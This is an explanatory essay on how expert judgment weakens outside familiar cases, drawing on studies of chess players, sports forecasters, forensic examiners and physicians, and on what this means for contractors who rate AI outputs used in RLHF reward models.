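# How expert judgment degrades outside familiar domains, and what that means for people who rate AI outputs

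## What is being asked, and what do the basic terms mean?

Expert judgment is skill at assessing a particular kind of case. People gain it mostly by working through many such cases and learning how they turned out. Experts often do worse on other kinds of cases, sometimes without noticing. Psychologists, physicians and forecasting researchers have studied this for decades. It now also matters to the companies that build AI systems, because they pay people to judge what their systems produce. A rater is anyone who does that work, whatever their training.

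Suppose a kidney specialist rates chatbot answers in the evenings. One task shows two answers to a question about blood thinners for a patient with a mechanical heart valve. The specialist prescribes some of these drugs, but a cardiologist would normally set the dose for this patient. Answer A is long and explains the mechanism neatly, while Answer B is short and recommends a different dose. The specialist leans towards A and selects it. The company will train a model on the record that A beat B, but that record doesn't show that the choice was close to a guess.

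Contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, rate answers from Google's chatbot Gemini. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that their guidelines used to tell them to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". In December 2024 the news site TechCrunch reported that Google had withdrawn this option. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives a niche cardiology question as an example of a prompt that contractors could no longer skip.

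How much such a choice matters depends on what the company does with it. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes Google as saying that the ratings help to measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". The Gemini contractors' work may therefore be closer to evaluation than to training. The link to training is clearer at OpenAI. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that thousands of contractors help to improve the company's models, and that several lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

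### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Developers usually use raters' choices to train a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. First, a developer takes a language model that can only continue a text and trains it on sample questions and answers until it responds like an assistant. Second, raters compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer records each prompt with the chosen and rejected answers. The developer uses these records, called preference data, to train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the first model altered to output a single number instead of text. That number is a score for how good an answer is. Third, the first model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make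 high-scoring answers more likely.

No rater needs to look at the answers in that last step. The kidney specialist's click about one patient with a heart valve therefore slightly raises the score of any later answer that resembles A, including answers about other patients.

Choices turn into scores by way of the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rank sports teams from the results of their matches:

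P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B. rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and exp raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. The probability is 0.5 if the scores are equal, 0.73 if A is one point ahead, and 0.95 if A is three points ahead. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes the reward model as a proxy built from comparisons rather than an absolute measure.

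The developer trains the reward model by adjusting it until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices raters made. The penalty for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's choice. This penalty is about 0.13 if the reward model already scores the chosen answer two points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points below, which leads to a stronger correction.

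Suppose many raters compare pairs of the same sort, and A is the better answer. If 80% of them pick A, the best-fitting gap is 1.39 points in favor of A. If only 55% pick A, because most are nearly guessing, the gap shrinks to 0.20, and the reward model still scores A higher, but only slightly. Mistakes from guessing are random error, which varies from rater to rater and tends to cancel when a developer pools enough ratings. But if 60% pick B because it sounds more confident, the best-fitting gap is −0.41, and the reward model scores the worse answer higher. This is shared error, which many raters make in the same direction. Adding raters only makes the wrong estimate more precise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of this case, in which a rater rewards confidence although the answer is wrong.

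Raters outside their field may be especially exposed to it, because developers may not tell them what to judge. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), developers often give expert raters no explicit criteria and expect the reward model to learn the criteria from the raters' choices. The paper also cautions that even experts can be lazy, or rely on rules of thumb, when they assess an answer's citations. The score then depends on whatever the raters responded to. A cardiologist comparing the two answers would probably respond to the dose. The kidney specialist, who could not check the dose, may have responded to the neat explanation, and in that case the reward model learns to score neat explanations highly.

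The standard formula also has no term for who made the choice. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, added one. They multiply the gap between the scores by a number β that depends on both the rater and the pair of answers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, however large the true gap between the answers. As β grows, the rater picks the better answer more reliably. A cardiologist would have a higher β than a kidney specialist on the question about the heart valve, and a lower one on a question about dialysis.

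Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested this with four simulated raters, each reliable in a different region, who gave feedback on two control tasks. In a simulated walking task, sending each comparison to the best-suited rater instead of a random one raised the average final reward from 259 to 890. In a pole-balancing task it rose from 396 to 756, though the results varied widely between runs. These are toy problems, and the experimenters knew every β because they had set it themselves, whereas nobody knows β for real people. Some developers also discard the data needed to estimate it. In the related practice of training models on labeled examples, most pipelines merge the labels by majority vote and drop the record of who gave each one, according to *REALM* (2026), a paper on learning from raters of uneven quality.

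### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

To tell whether the kidney specialist chose well, we need a standard that does not depend on the specialist, such as a later outcome, a laboratory result or a checked calculation. Accuracy is the share of judgments that are right by such a standard. Some comparisons have no such standard. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where a rater can prefer one but there is no right answer. Even when a question has a right answer, both answers being compared may be wrong, one less badly than the other. For comparisons, then, accuracy is the share of pairs in which the rater picks the answer that is better by the independent standard.

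Accuracy leaves out how sure the judge was. Calibration is the match between a judge's stated confidence and the share of judgments that prove right. When a well-calibrated judge says "80%", about 80 in 100 of those judgments are correct. A judge can be well calibrated and still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The forecaster lacks discrimination, which is how far a judge gives higher probabilities to things that turn out true than to things that turn out false.

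The Brier score reflects both. It is the average, over all the statements, of the squared difference between the probability the judge gave and the outcome (1 if the statement proved true, 0 if it proved false). Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, for a judge who is always certain and always wrong. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25, which makes that score a useful baseline for knowing nothing.

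Suppose a judge says "80%" about every choice and is right 80 times in 100 on familiar cases. Each correct choice adds 0.2² = 0.04 and each wrong one adds 0.8² = 0.64, so the average is 0.80 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.64 = 0.16. On unfamiliar cases the judge still says "80%" but is right only 55 times in 100, so the average rises to 0.55 × 0.04 + 0.45 × 0.64 = 0.31. That is worse than the 0.25 from always saying "50%", so anyone acting on the judge's probabilities would do better to replace them all with 50% on these cases.

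The score on unfamiliar cases exceeds 0.25 mostly because the judge is overconfident. Had the judge said "55%" on those cases, the score would have been just under 0.25, about the same as knowing nothing. The difference of roughly 0.06 comes from poor calibration, and a judge who noticed the drop in accuracy could avoid it. Discrimination also gets worse. If A is the better answer in half of the pairs and the judge errs equally often on either side, then on familiar cases the judge gives the statement "A is better" an average probability of 68% when it is true and 32% when it is false. On unfamiliar cases, the averages are 53% and 47%. Lower confidence would not widen that gap, because the judge can barely tell the good answers from the bad ones.

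Still, being right 55 times in 100 is better than chance. The judge's choices hold a little information even where the stated probabilities do harm, which is a reason to be careful about discarding them. Ordinary preference data doesn't distinguish a choice with an 80% chance of being right from one with a 55% chance. Some developers ask raters how much better the chosen answer is, on scales of five or eight steps. Early work at the AI company Anthropic used eight steps, but the ratings still went into the reward model as a plain choice between two answers, as Lambert notes. Such a scale would not fully solve the problem anyway, because a rater can think that A is much better than B with little reason for thinking so.

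### What makes a case unfamiliar

A case is familiar if it resembles the cases the judge learned from with feedback. A case's distance is how much it differs from those cases, and it can differ in more than one way.

A case can be unfamiliar because it belongs to another field, as the heart valve does for the kidney specialist. Someone else has the skill, so a company could in principle pass the question on to them. A case can also be of a rare type within the judge's own field, such as a kidney disease that most specialists see once in a career. This is harder to spot because the rater's degree and job title match the question, so a company that assigns work by job title wouldn't notice a problem. Finally, the object may be new to everyone, so that no judge has had feedback on anything much like it and there is no one to pass it to.

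In Daniels-Koch and Freedman's model, every available rater can have a low β on some comparisons. In their simulation, these comparisons lie in the gaps between the raters' regions. This fits a question that falls between two specialties better than an unprecedented one, but in both cases even the best rater in the pool is unreliable.

Difficulty, as used here, is a property of the case itself, whereas familiarity depends on how the case relates to a particular person's history. A radiologist who has read thousands of scans for hairline fractures, and has learned each time what the surgeon found, may still miss many of them because the cracks are faint. Those cases are familiar to the radiologist but hard. The question about the heart valve might be routine for any cardiologist, and so easy by the usual measure, but it is still unfamiliar to the kidney specialist.

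The distinction between difficulty and distance from one's field matters because many studies vary only difficulty. If experts get 80% of the easy questions right and 60% of the hard ones, that doesn't measure how well they do outside their field. A better design gives the same questions to two groups, such as questions about hearts and kidneys to both cardiologists and kidney specialists. If both groups do worse on the kidney questions, those questions are harder, but if each group does worse on the other's questions, distance is lowering their scores. This test doesn't work for objects that are new to everyone, because no group is familiar with them. A low score could then reflect either difficulty or novelty, and it will often be impossible to tell which.

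AI outputs in late 2026 can be unfamiliar in any of these ways. Cox (2026) found in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that raters at OpenAI read real ChatGPT conversations. People ask chatbots about everything, so raters are bound to see questions from outside their fields. Companies look for specialists. GlobalLogic drew its first raters for Google mostly from teachers and has small groups with highly specialized knowledge, according to the article that Casilli quotes. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) describes start-ups that now pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. But a specialist may see few ordinary cases. Lambert writes that machine-generated data dominate where models are more reliable than people, and that human work has moved towards writing prompts and challenging tasks at the edge of what models can do. Those tasks are likely to include rare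 types of case within a field. Models also write original proofs and carry out long projects as agents, and hardly anyone has judged many such outputs and then learned whether their judgments were right.

Automatic checking may tilt the mix further. Where a program can verify an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can train a model on the result of the check without a rater's opinion. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's first pass over large amounts of text. The balance between human and AI feedback at the leading companies is not public, but Lambert reports that they still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. If programs handle the checkable questions and AI judges handle the routine ones, a growing share of what reaches human raters will be cases that they have had little chance to learn from.

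## Why does expert skill depend on familiar cases?

How much unfamiliar cases affect raters depends on what expert skill consists of. Much of the evidence comes from chess, where ratings measure skill precisely and researchers can set up any position they need. In the early 1970s, the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for a few seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. Strong players did far better than weak ones when the position came from a real game. When the pieces were placed at random, most of that lead disappeared, although later studies found that a little remains. Better general memory doesn't explain this difference, because it would have helped with both kinds of position.

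Chase and Simon concluded that strong players remember small groups of pieces, called chunks, while beginners have to remember single pieces. Chassy and Gobet (2011) explain in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* that some chunks also bring to mind the moves that tend to work in such positions. Chase and Simon estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Other estimates range from 10,000 to 300,000, and Chassy and Gobet note that they are based on computer simulations of the memory task, not direct counts.

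Simon defined intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", and Kahneman and Klein (2009) endorse this definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. A cue in the situation calls up something in memory, which supplies the answer. Klein had seen this in fire commanders, who usually considered just one plan. They recognized the type of fire, imagined carrying out the plan that came to mind, and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. Nurses in a unit for newborns could likewise spot dangerous infections before blood tests turned positive, but at first could not say how. Researchers identified the signs the nurses were using by asking them about particular cases. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

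Even in chess, skill may depend on more than recognizing familiar patterns. Lane and Chang, in *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, tested 79 players and argue that strong players remember positions better partly because they understand the ideas behind them. Such general ideas might apply to new positions where stored patterns would not.

### When experience produces skill

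If skilled intuition is recognition, a person needs something reliable to recognize and a chance to learn it. Kahneman and Klein make these their two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgment: environment validity, meaning that observable cues reliably predict the outcome, and long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Stock-picking fails the first condition. If public information could predict a share's price, traders would already have acted on it and the price would have moved. A valid environment can still involve a lot of chance. Good poker players lose many hands, but some bets are reliably better than others, and players learn to find them with practice. The second condition can fail even for an experienced professional. Kahneman and Klein's example is a fire crew in a skyscraper whose steel supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. There may be signs that the building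 will collapse, but the crew has had no opportunity to learn them.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls settings where this happens "wicked" environments. In one example, an early twentieth-century doctor often sensed that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, without washing hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. Each new case then seemed to confirm the doctor's hunches.

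People who rate AI outputs have little chance to improve at telling good answers from bad if they never learn which answer was right, however many pairs they compare. Scoring them by how often they agree with one another would give them plenty of feedback, but they would learn to predict other raters' choices, including the errors that most raters share.

Some professions meet the two conditions much better than others. In a 1992 review of the evidence, the psychologist James Shanteau found real expertise in several groups, including livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Experts did better where outcomes were predictable and feedback was good. It also helped if what they were judging didn't change.

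Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap, which depends on what other investors already expect. The tasks in each pair involve nearly the same subject matter, so it is hard for anyone, including the expert, to see where the skill stops.

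### Chess players outside their openings

The clearest measurement of how much familiarity helps comes from chess players who specialize in different openings, the sequences of moves that start a game. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), asked these players to remember positions and solve problems from inside and outside their specialties. The players had different specialties but similar general skill, so differences in difficulty can't easily explain the results, as in the earlier comparison of cardiologists and kidney specialists.

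On material from their own openings, the players performed about as well as people one standard deviation above them in general skill. That is 200 points on the usual chess rating scale, and a player with a 200-point advantage has roughly a 76% chance of winning. Chassy and Gobet describe the result as a loss, saying that a grandmaster outside the specialty would play only like a master. The gap is large even though the familiar and unfamiliar material both come from chess, with the same rules.

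In familiar positions, the players followed a few lines of play many moves ahead. In unfamiliar ones, they considered more options but followed each less far, presumably because they could not tell as quickly which moves deserved attention.

A different problem arises when the position looks familiar but the familiar answer isn't the best one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?*, gave 34 strong players a position and unlimited time to find the shortest win. The "smothered mate", a famous trick that players learn early, wins in five moves, but a less familiar solution wins in three. Players who missed the shorter win then saw the same position with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. The researchers also gave this second version to 24 weaker players. The table shows how many in each group found the three-move win.

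| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found it with the familiar solution present | Found it with the familiar solution removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | not tested |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

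When the familiar solution was available, international masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, masters about as well as Class B, and candidate masters no better than Class C. The groups in each comparison are three standard deviations apart in skill. This is a rough measure, because it comes from one position and both scores in the last comparison were zero. An earlier experiment by Pertti Saariluoma had a similar result. When a familiar but inferior solution was available, only 11% of the choices were the best one. In a matched group working on positions without it, 69% of players found the best solution.

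All of the players saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter, but those who failed typically gave up after eight or nine seconds. When the smothered mate was removed from the position, candidate masters needed two minutes on average to find the shorter win. Part of the effect may therefore come from players stopping too soon because they already had a good answer. Bilalić and colleagues point out that the players who succeeded looked no longer than those who failed, so effort alone doesn't explain who succeeded. But a longer search might still have helped some of those who failed.

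Twelve other strong players who knew both solutions predicted that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one, but only 18% of masters and no candidate masters did.

### Basketball experts and jars of marbles

These experiments all used chess. Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016), in *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, instead kept the logic of a task the same and changed everything else about it. They studied writers, analysts and executives at the sports network ESPN who regularly predict playoff series in the National Basketball Association. The first team to win four games wins the series, so a series lasts at most seven games. Each expert estimated a given team's probability of winning each game and, separately, its probability of winning the series.

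The chances an expert gives for single games imply a chance of winning the series. If a team has a 65% chance in each of its four home games and 45% in each of its three away games, and the games are independent, its chance of winning the series is 64.1%. An expert who gives those chances for the games but 60% for the series is off by 4.1 percentage points. This error measures consistency rather than accuracy, because it doesn't depend on who won. Across the full sample, the experts' average error was 6.8 points, compared with 12.9 for readers of an ESPN blog.

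Months later, 44 of the experts received a puzzle about seven jars, each holding 100 black and red marbles. They had to give the probability that at least four marbles would be black if someone drew one from each jar. The proportions in the jars matched the probabilities the experts had given for the games of an earlier series, though they were not told this. Each black marble represented a win, so the calculation was the same as for the series.

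On 143 matched problems, the experts' average error rose from 6.6 points for basketball to 13.5 for marbles. Repeating the percentage of black marbles in the first jar would have cut their error on marbles by 4.3 points. The experts who were most consistent about basketball were hardly more consistent than the rest about marbles (a correlation of 0.08).

The last puzzle was the same for everyone, with 95 black marbles and 5 red ones in every jar. To get fewer than four black marbles, one must draw at least four red ones. There are 35 ways to choose which four jars give red, 21 ways to choose five and 7 ways to choose six, so the probability is:

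35 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95³ + 21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95² + 7 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95 + 0.05⁷ ≈ 0.00019

The chance of at least four black marbles is therefore about 99.98%. Sixty percent of the experts said 95%, and only 27% said 99% or 100%. An answer of 95% implies one failure in 20 attempts, but the true rate is about one in 5,200. In all four cases where an expert gave a basketball team a 95% chance of winning each game, that expert gave the team a 99% or 100% chance of winning the series. These are only four answers, and the form capped single-game estimates at 95%, but they suggest that the experts knew from watching basketball that a dominant team almost never loses a long series, but didn't understand the reason well enough to apply it to marbles.

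Another possible explanation is that the basketball answers were easier to keep consistent because the experts produced the game probabilities themselves but only read the marble counts. Lack of effort seems a less likely explanation, because the typical expert spent nine minutes on the puzzles and improved along the way. The version published in *Management Science* in 2019 keeps the main conclusion that performance fell sharply without the familiar context.

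Something similar may happen when professionals change employers. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found that star security analysts who changed firms did worse for at least five years on average. Those who moved with their teammates showed no significant decline. People who move alone may differ from those who move in groups, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that some of what looks like one person's skill depends on colleagues and tools. A specialist who rates chatbot answers alone at home also works without those colleagues and tools.

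### Experts who cope with new cases

Klein views experts more favorably than these results suggest. Someone who knows what normal cases look like can notice an abnormal one, and Klein counts this as a mark of real expertise. Some physicians are good at realizing that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar disease, and they then stop relying on recognition and search for the diagnosis deliberately. Kahneman is more interested in professionals who use their knowledge for a purpose it doesn't suit and don't notice the problem. Both patterns occur, and a later section covers how well confidence distinguishes them.

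Adaptive expertise is psychologists' term for the ability to change one's methods when a new kind of problem requires it. Bilalić and colleagues explain why experts might have more of it than beginners. People who learn more patterns also learn finer distinctions between them and acquire a wider range of methods. The grandmasters in their experiment fit this account, since all six saw the smothered mate first and still found the better move. In that experiment, more knowledge of chess made players less likely to get stuck.

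Some of the best-known evidence that expertise makes people rigid is weaker than it looks. One study found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the water level in a tilted glass, but a better-controlled replication found the opposite. In another study, researchers changed the rules of bridge. Deep changes hurt experts more than novices, although the experts still played better. Bilalić and colleagues object that bridge with new rules is a new game, so the result doesn't show that experts are inflexible at their own. That objection is fair, but the result still suggests that experts may lose some of their advantage when they leave their own game.

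Fingerprint examiners offer a better test, because nearly every print they see comes from a finger that is new to them. In *Expertise with unfamiliar objects is flexible to changes in task*, Searston and Tangen (2017) asked 16 examiners and 16 students to find the one print with a different type of pattern among 40, a task new to both groups. The examiners succeeded 92% of the time and the students 32%. When asked to find the one upside-down face of a different sex, the examiners scored 74% and the students 61%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the examiners took almost twice as long. In a second experiment, new groups of the same size saw pairs of images for 0.4 seconds. The examiners were better than the students at telling whether two prints came from the same finger, but about equal at telling whether two upside-down faces belonged to the same person.

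Examiners' skill has limits even with fingerprints. According to *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search* (2021), they search efficiently for features that help to identify a print, but not for less useful features or in scrambled images.

*Jack of all trades, master of one* (Growns, Dunn and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that skill can partly carry over to unfamiliar tasks. The study tested 93 novices and 85 forensic examiners who specialize in faces, fingerprints or firearms. Everyone judged whether two images came from the same source, such as two cartridge cases fired from the same gun. One of the four tasks used marks from made-up stamping tools, which no participant had seen before. The scores below measure how well people told matches from non-matches, with zero meaning guessing.

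| Task | Examiners from that field | Examiners from other fields | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.19 | 1.91 | 1.65 |
| Fingerprints | 2.91 | 1.60 | 0.38 |
| Firearms | 3.39 | 3.16 | 2.31 |
| Made-up objects | none exist | 2.29 | 1.41 |

Examiners from other fields had about half the specialists' advantage over novices on faces and fingerprints, and nearly four-fifths of it on firearms. These results are compatible with Searston and Tangen's, because groups of 16 would usually be too small to reveal an advantage as modest as the one outside examiners had on faces.

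The examiners' training may not have produced this advantage. People with a good eye for detail may be more likely to take up forensic work, and Growns and colleagues did not test anyone before training. They also recruited fewer examiners than planned, including only 13 face specialists, and changed their analysis as a result. An examiner's score in their own field did not predict their score in the other fields (correlation −0.09). This matters for choosing raters, because the best specialist was no safer a choice than an average one once the material changed.

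### What decides whether skill carries over

Expert skill seems to carry over to a new case to the extent that the case contains cues the expert has learned and those cues still mean the same thing. The fingerprint examiners kept a huge lead on a new task that had familiar cues. The basketball experts' errors doubled when they had to do a familiar calculation without the cues they were used to. Examiners who moved to another forensic field were in between, perhaps because comparing two images for small differences is a similar activity whatever the images show. A shared logical structure helps only people who have learned the logic explicitly or who stop and work it out. One of the ESPN experts spent more than 20 minutes on the marble questions, apparently simulating the draws, and got every answer right to the nearest percentage point.

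Expert judgment is worst when a familiar cue is present but its meaning has changed. A nurse who learned the signs of infection on an adult ward could misjudge a newborn, and a chess master who sees the smothered mate stops looking for a faster win. The kidney specialist from the earlier example faces a similar risk, because the drug names and blood tests in the two answers are familiar, but the same test result can call for a different dose when the patient has a mechanical heart valve. A question about a rare heart operation might be safer, because the specialist would know at once that it was outside their expertise.

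Klein's point about anomalies therefore holds best when a case looks strange. It also depends on the expert being able to act on what they notice. Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters and engineers tend to refuse questions outside their competence, partly because they know who could answer them better. The contractors who rated Gemini's answers could no longer refuse such questions.

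## How much less accurate are clinicians outside their usual cases?

Physicians often have to judge cases outside their specialty, and a later test or the course of the illness may show whether they were right. This makes them a closer match than chess players for people who rate AI outputs outside their own field. But unfamiliar cases may also be harder or involve sicker patients, and studies differ in how well they separate the effect of unfamiliarity from these other factors.

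Hashem, Chi and Friedman (2003), in *Medical errors as a result of specialization*, studied the direction of physicians' errors. They asked 32 board-certified physicians from four subspecialties of internal medicine to reason aloud through four patient cases each. The physicians thought of more diagnoses from their own specialty than from others, and gave those diagnoses higher probabilities. The researchers concluded that specialists "pull" cases toward their own field.

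Hard cases may lower everyone's accuracy, but difficulty alone can't easily explain why heart specialists lean toward heart disease and lung specialists toward lung disease. The experiment therefore comes fairly close to isolating the effect of specialty. It is better evidence for the direction of this tendency than for its size, because it covers only 128 workups and because assigning a higher probability to a familiar disease doesn't always lead to a wrong final diagnosis.

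Specialists may be drawn to diagnoses from their own field partly because of a habit that works well in their own clinics. Cardiologists mostly see patients whom another doctor already suspects of having heart trouble, so it makes sense for them to consider heart disease first. Suppose that heart failure is four times as common as pneumonia among breathless patients in a heart clinic, and that a certain finding is three times as common in pneumonia as in heart failure. In a clinic patient with that finding, the odds are 4 to 3 in favor of heart failure, a probability of 57%. On a general ward where the two diseases are equally common, the same finding makes the odds of heart failure 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. A cardiologist who uses the clinic's starting odds on the ward will diagnose heart failure in these patients and be wrong three times out of four.

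### Patients in the care of another field's specialist

*Do subspecialists working outside of their specialty provide less efficient and lower-quality care?* (Weingarten, Lloyd and colleagues, 2002) examined records of 5,112 admissions under 301 physicians at six hospitals around Cleveland, Ohio. The patients had pneumonia, a heart attack, heart failure or bleeding in the upper digestive tract. A quarter of them were treated by subspecialists from another field, such as a kidney specialist treating pneumonia. These patients had longer stays for three of the four conditions.

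| Condition | Extra length of stay, compared with subspecialists in the right field | Extra length of stay, compared with general internists |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 23% | 16% |
| Upper digestive bleeding | 22% | 15% |
| Pneumonia | 14% | 18% |

Patients treated by a subspecialist in the wrong field also had 46% higher odds of dying in the hospital than those treated by one in the right field. If 8% of patients died under the right subspecialist, about 11% would die under the wrong one. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.047, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05), and it doesn't show that patients would have been more likely to survive under a general internist.

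Weingarten and colleagues adjusted all these figures for how ill the patients were, but the standard scoring system they used can correct only for what it records. A kidney specialist may be treating a pneumonia patient because the patient is on dialysis, and that patient might stay longer under any doctor. The economist Joseph Doyle warns in *Physician Characteristics and Patient Survival* (2020) that the way patients are sorted among physicians can distort comparisons of their patients' survival. The Cleveland results therefore reflect differences between patients as well as physicians' unfamiliarity with the cases. Length of stay is also only loosely related to accuracy, because a physician who has the right diagnosis may keep a patient longer out of caution.

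### Vague complaints and common diseases

Written cases avoid the sorting problem, because every physician gets the same patients. In *Correlates of Diagnostic Accuracy in Patients with Nonspecific Complaints*, Hertwig, Meier and colleagues (2013) gave 112 physicians the histories of six people who had come to a Swiss emergency department with vague problems such as weakness or tiredness. Each physician listed the three diagnoses they thought most likely. A seventh history described a typical heart attack, and all but one physician recognized it.

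Emergency physicians and hospital internists listed the correct diagnosis for an average of 3.4 of the six vague histories, and family doctors for 2.6. All the doctors read the same histories, so difficulty can't explain the gap, but age might, since the family doctors were 18 years older on average. The choice of cases might also explain it, because they came from an emergency department and experts in emergency medicine decided the right answers. Hertwig and colleagues acknowledge that family doctors might have compared better on the vague complaints they usually see. The study didn't include such cases, so it is only half of the two-way test described earlier for cardiologists and kidney specialists.

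Accuracy fell slightly with clinical experience (a correlation of −0.25). Some of this may reflect differences between specialties, because the family doctors were much older. Hertwig and colleagues also speculate that vague complaints have so many causes that even an experienced doctor sees few patients with each one, and so gets little useful feedback.

Physicians did better when the correct diagnosis was common. The table shows what share of the hospital's patients with vague complaints had each diagnosis.

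| Correct diagnosis | Share of such patients | Physicians who ranked it first | Most frequent wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary tract infection | 9% | 64% | Pneumonia, cerebrovascular disease |
| Frailty | 7% | 30% | Cerebrovascular disease, infection |
| Heart failure (first patient) | 6% | 44% | Pneumonia, diabetes |
| Pneumonia | 6% | 32% | Cerebrovascular disease, neurological disease |
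| Heart failure (second patient) | 6% | 14% | Dementia, cancer |
| Valium intoxication | 4% | 18% | Psychiatric disorder, underactive thyroid |

The correlation between how common a diagnosis was and how often physicians got it right is 0.82, but it rests on only six cases. Without the urinary tract infection, it drops to 0.45, which could easily be due to chance. Familiarity with a disease also didn't help much unless physicians picked out the right clue. All of them must have known heart failure well, yet three times as many recognized it in the first patient who had it as in the second. The second patient's history contained only one helpful clue, breathlessness on exertion. Of the 17 physicians who considered that clue crucial, 13 got the diagnosis right, compared with three of the other 95.

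### The same field but a less practiced type of case

Dermatology textbooks and training programs have mostly shown disease on light skin, so researchers can use cases on dark skin to study unfamiliar cases within a single field. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians from 39 countries for *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. The physicians saw one photograph of each case and named up to three possible diseases.

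Dermatologists listed the right disease among their possible diagnoses 38% of the time, and primary care physicians 19%. These rates are low partly because the physicians saw only one picture and had to name the disease themselves. Across all participants, accuracy was four percentage points lower on dark skin than on light skin. For dermatologists, the gap was clear only in their first-choice diagnoses, where it was five points.

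So the loss from moving to a less practiced type of case was much smaller than the 19-point gap between specialists and generalists. But the loss was much larger for some diseases. Dermatologists' first choice was right 20 points less often on dark skin for Lyme disease and 18 points less often for atopic dermatitis, a common form of eczema. The typical Lyme rash is a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin but can look brown, black or purple on dark skin. The dermatologists did better on dark skin for only one of the eight main diseases, lichen planus, whose typical violet color is more common there. They seem to have lost the most accuracy when the sign they had learned to look for looks different on dark skin.

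That still leaves two explanations. Doctors may have seen too few cases on dark skin, or redness may be harder to see there even with experience. Groh and colleagues found some support for the first. Primary care physicians who said that most or all of their patients were white had a larger gap, of seven points. They found no such link among dermatologists.

Shammoon, Coulson and colleagues (2025), in *Does clinical exposure to different skin tones during training improve diagnostic ability?*, tested the first explanation more directly. They quizzed 411 medical students and doctors on 11 conditions, each shown once on white skin and once on darker skin. Those who mostly saw white patients got, on average, 0.40 more conditions right on white skin than on darker skin. Those who mostly saw non-white patients had almost the same gap, 0.46, so seeing more patients with darker skin apparently didn't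 help.

This is weaker evidence against the exposure explanation than it sounds. The whole gap was less than half a condition, and the difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about a third of a condition either way, so exposure could still remove more than half of the gap. The groups also differed in training. About half of those who mostly saw non-white patients were doctors who had qualified abroad, compared with 9% of the others.

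Doctors may also learn little from exposure if they get no feedback. Scott and Campbell (2018) write in *The gaps in specialists' diagnoses* that physicians who discover a colleague's diagnostic error rarely tell that colleague, for fear of damaging the relationship.

*Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies, all from North America or Europe. Accuracy was lower on darker skin in 11 of them, higher in three and about the same in two. One of the three studies that found higher accuracy was done after a medical school had added many more images of darker skin to its teaching, which suggests that examples with known answers may help where ordinary exposure does not. Ding and colleagues rate the evidence as very uncertain. They add that nobody has run such a study in a place where most people have darker skin, so researchers can't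 yet tell whether clinicians lack practice with darker skin or whether it is inherently harder to diagnose.

In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, a program that was about equally accurate on all skin tones suggested a diagnosis after each physician had answered. On the eight main diseases, the suggestions raised the accuracy of primary care physicians' first choice from 13% to 22%, but widened the gap between their accuracy on light and dark skin by five percentage points. One possible reason is that they knew less about which suggestions to rule out on dark skin. Raters who use an AI tool to check unfamiliar answers could have the same trouble.

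### When generalists do better

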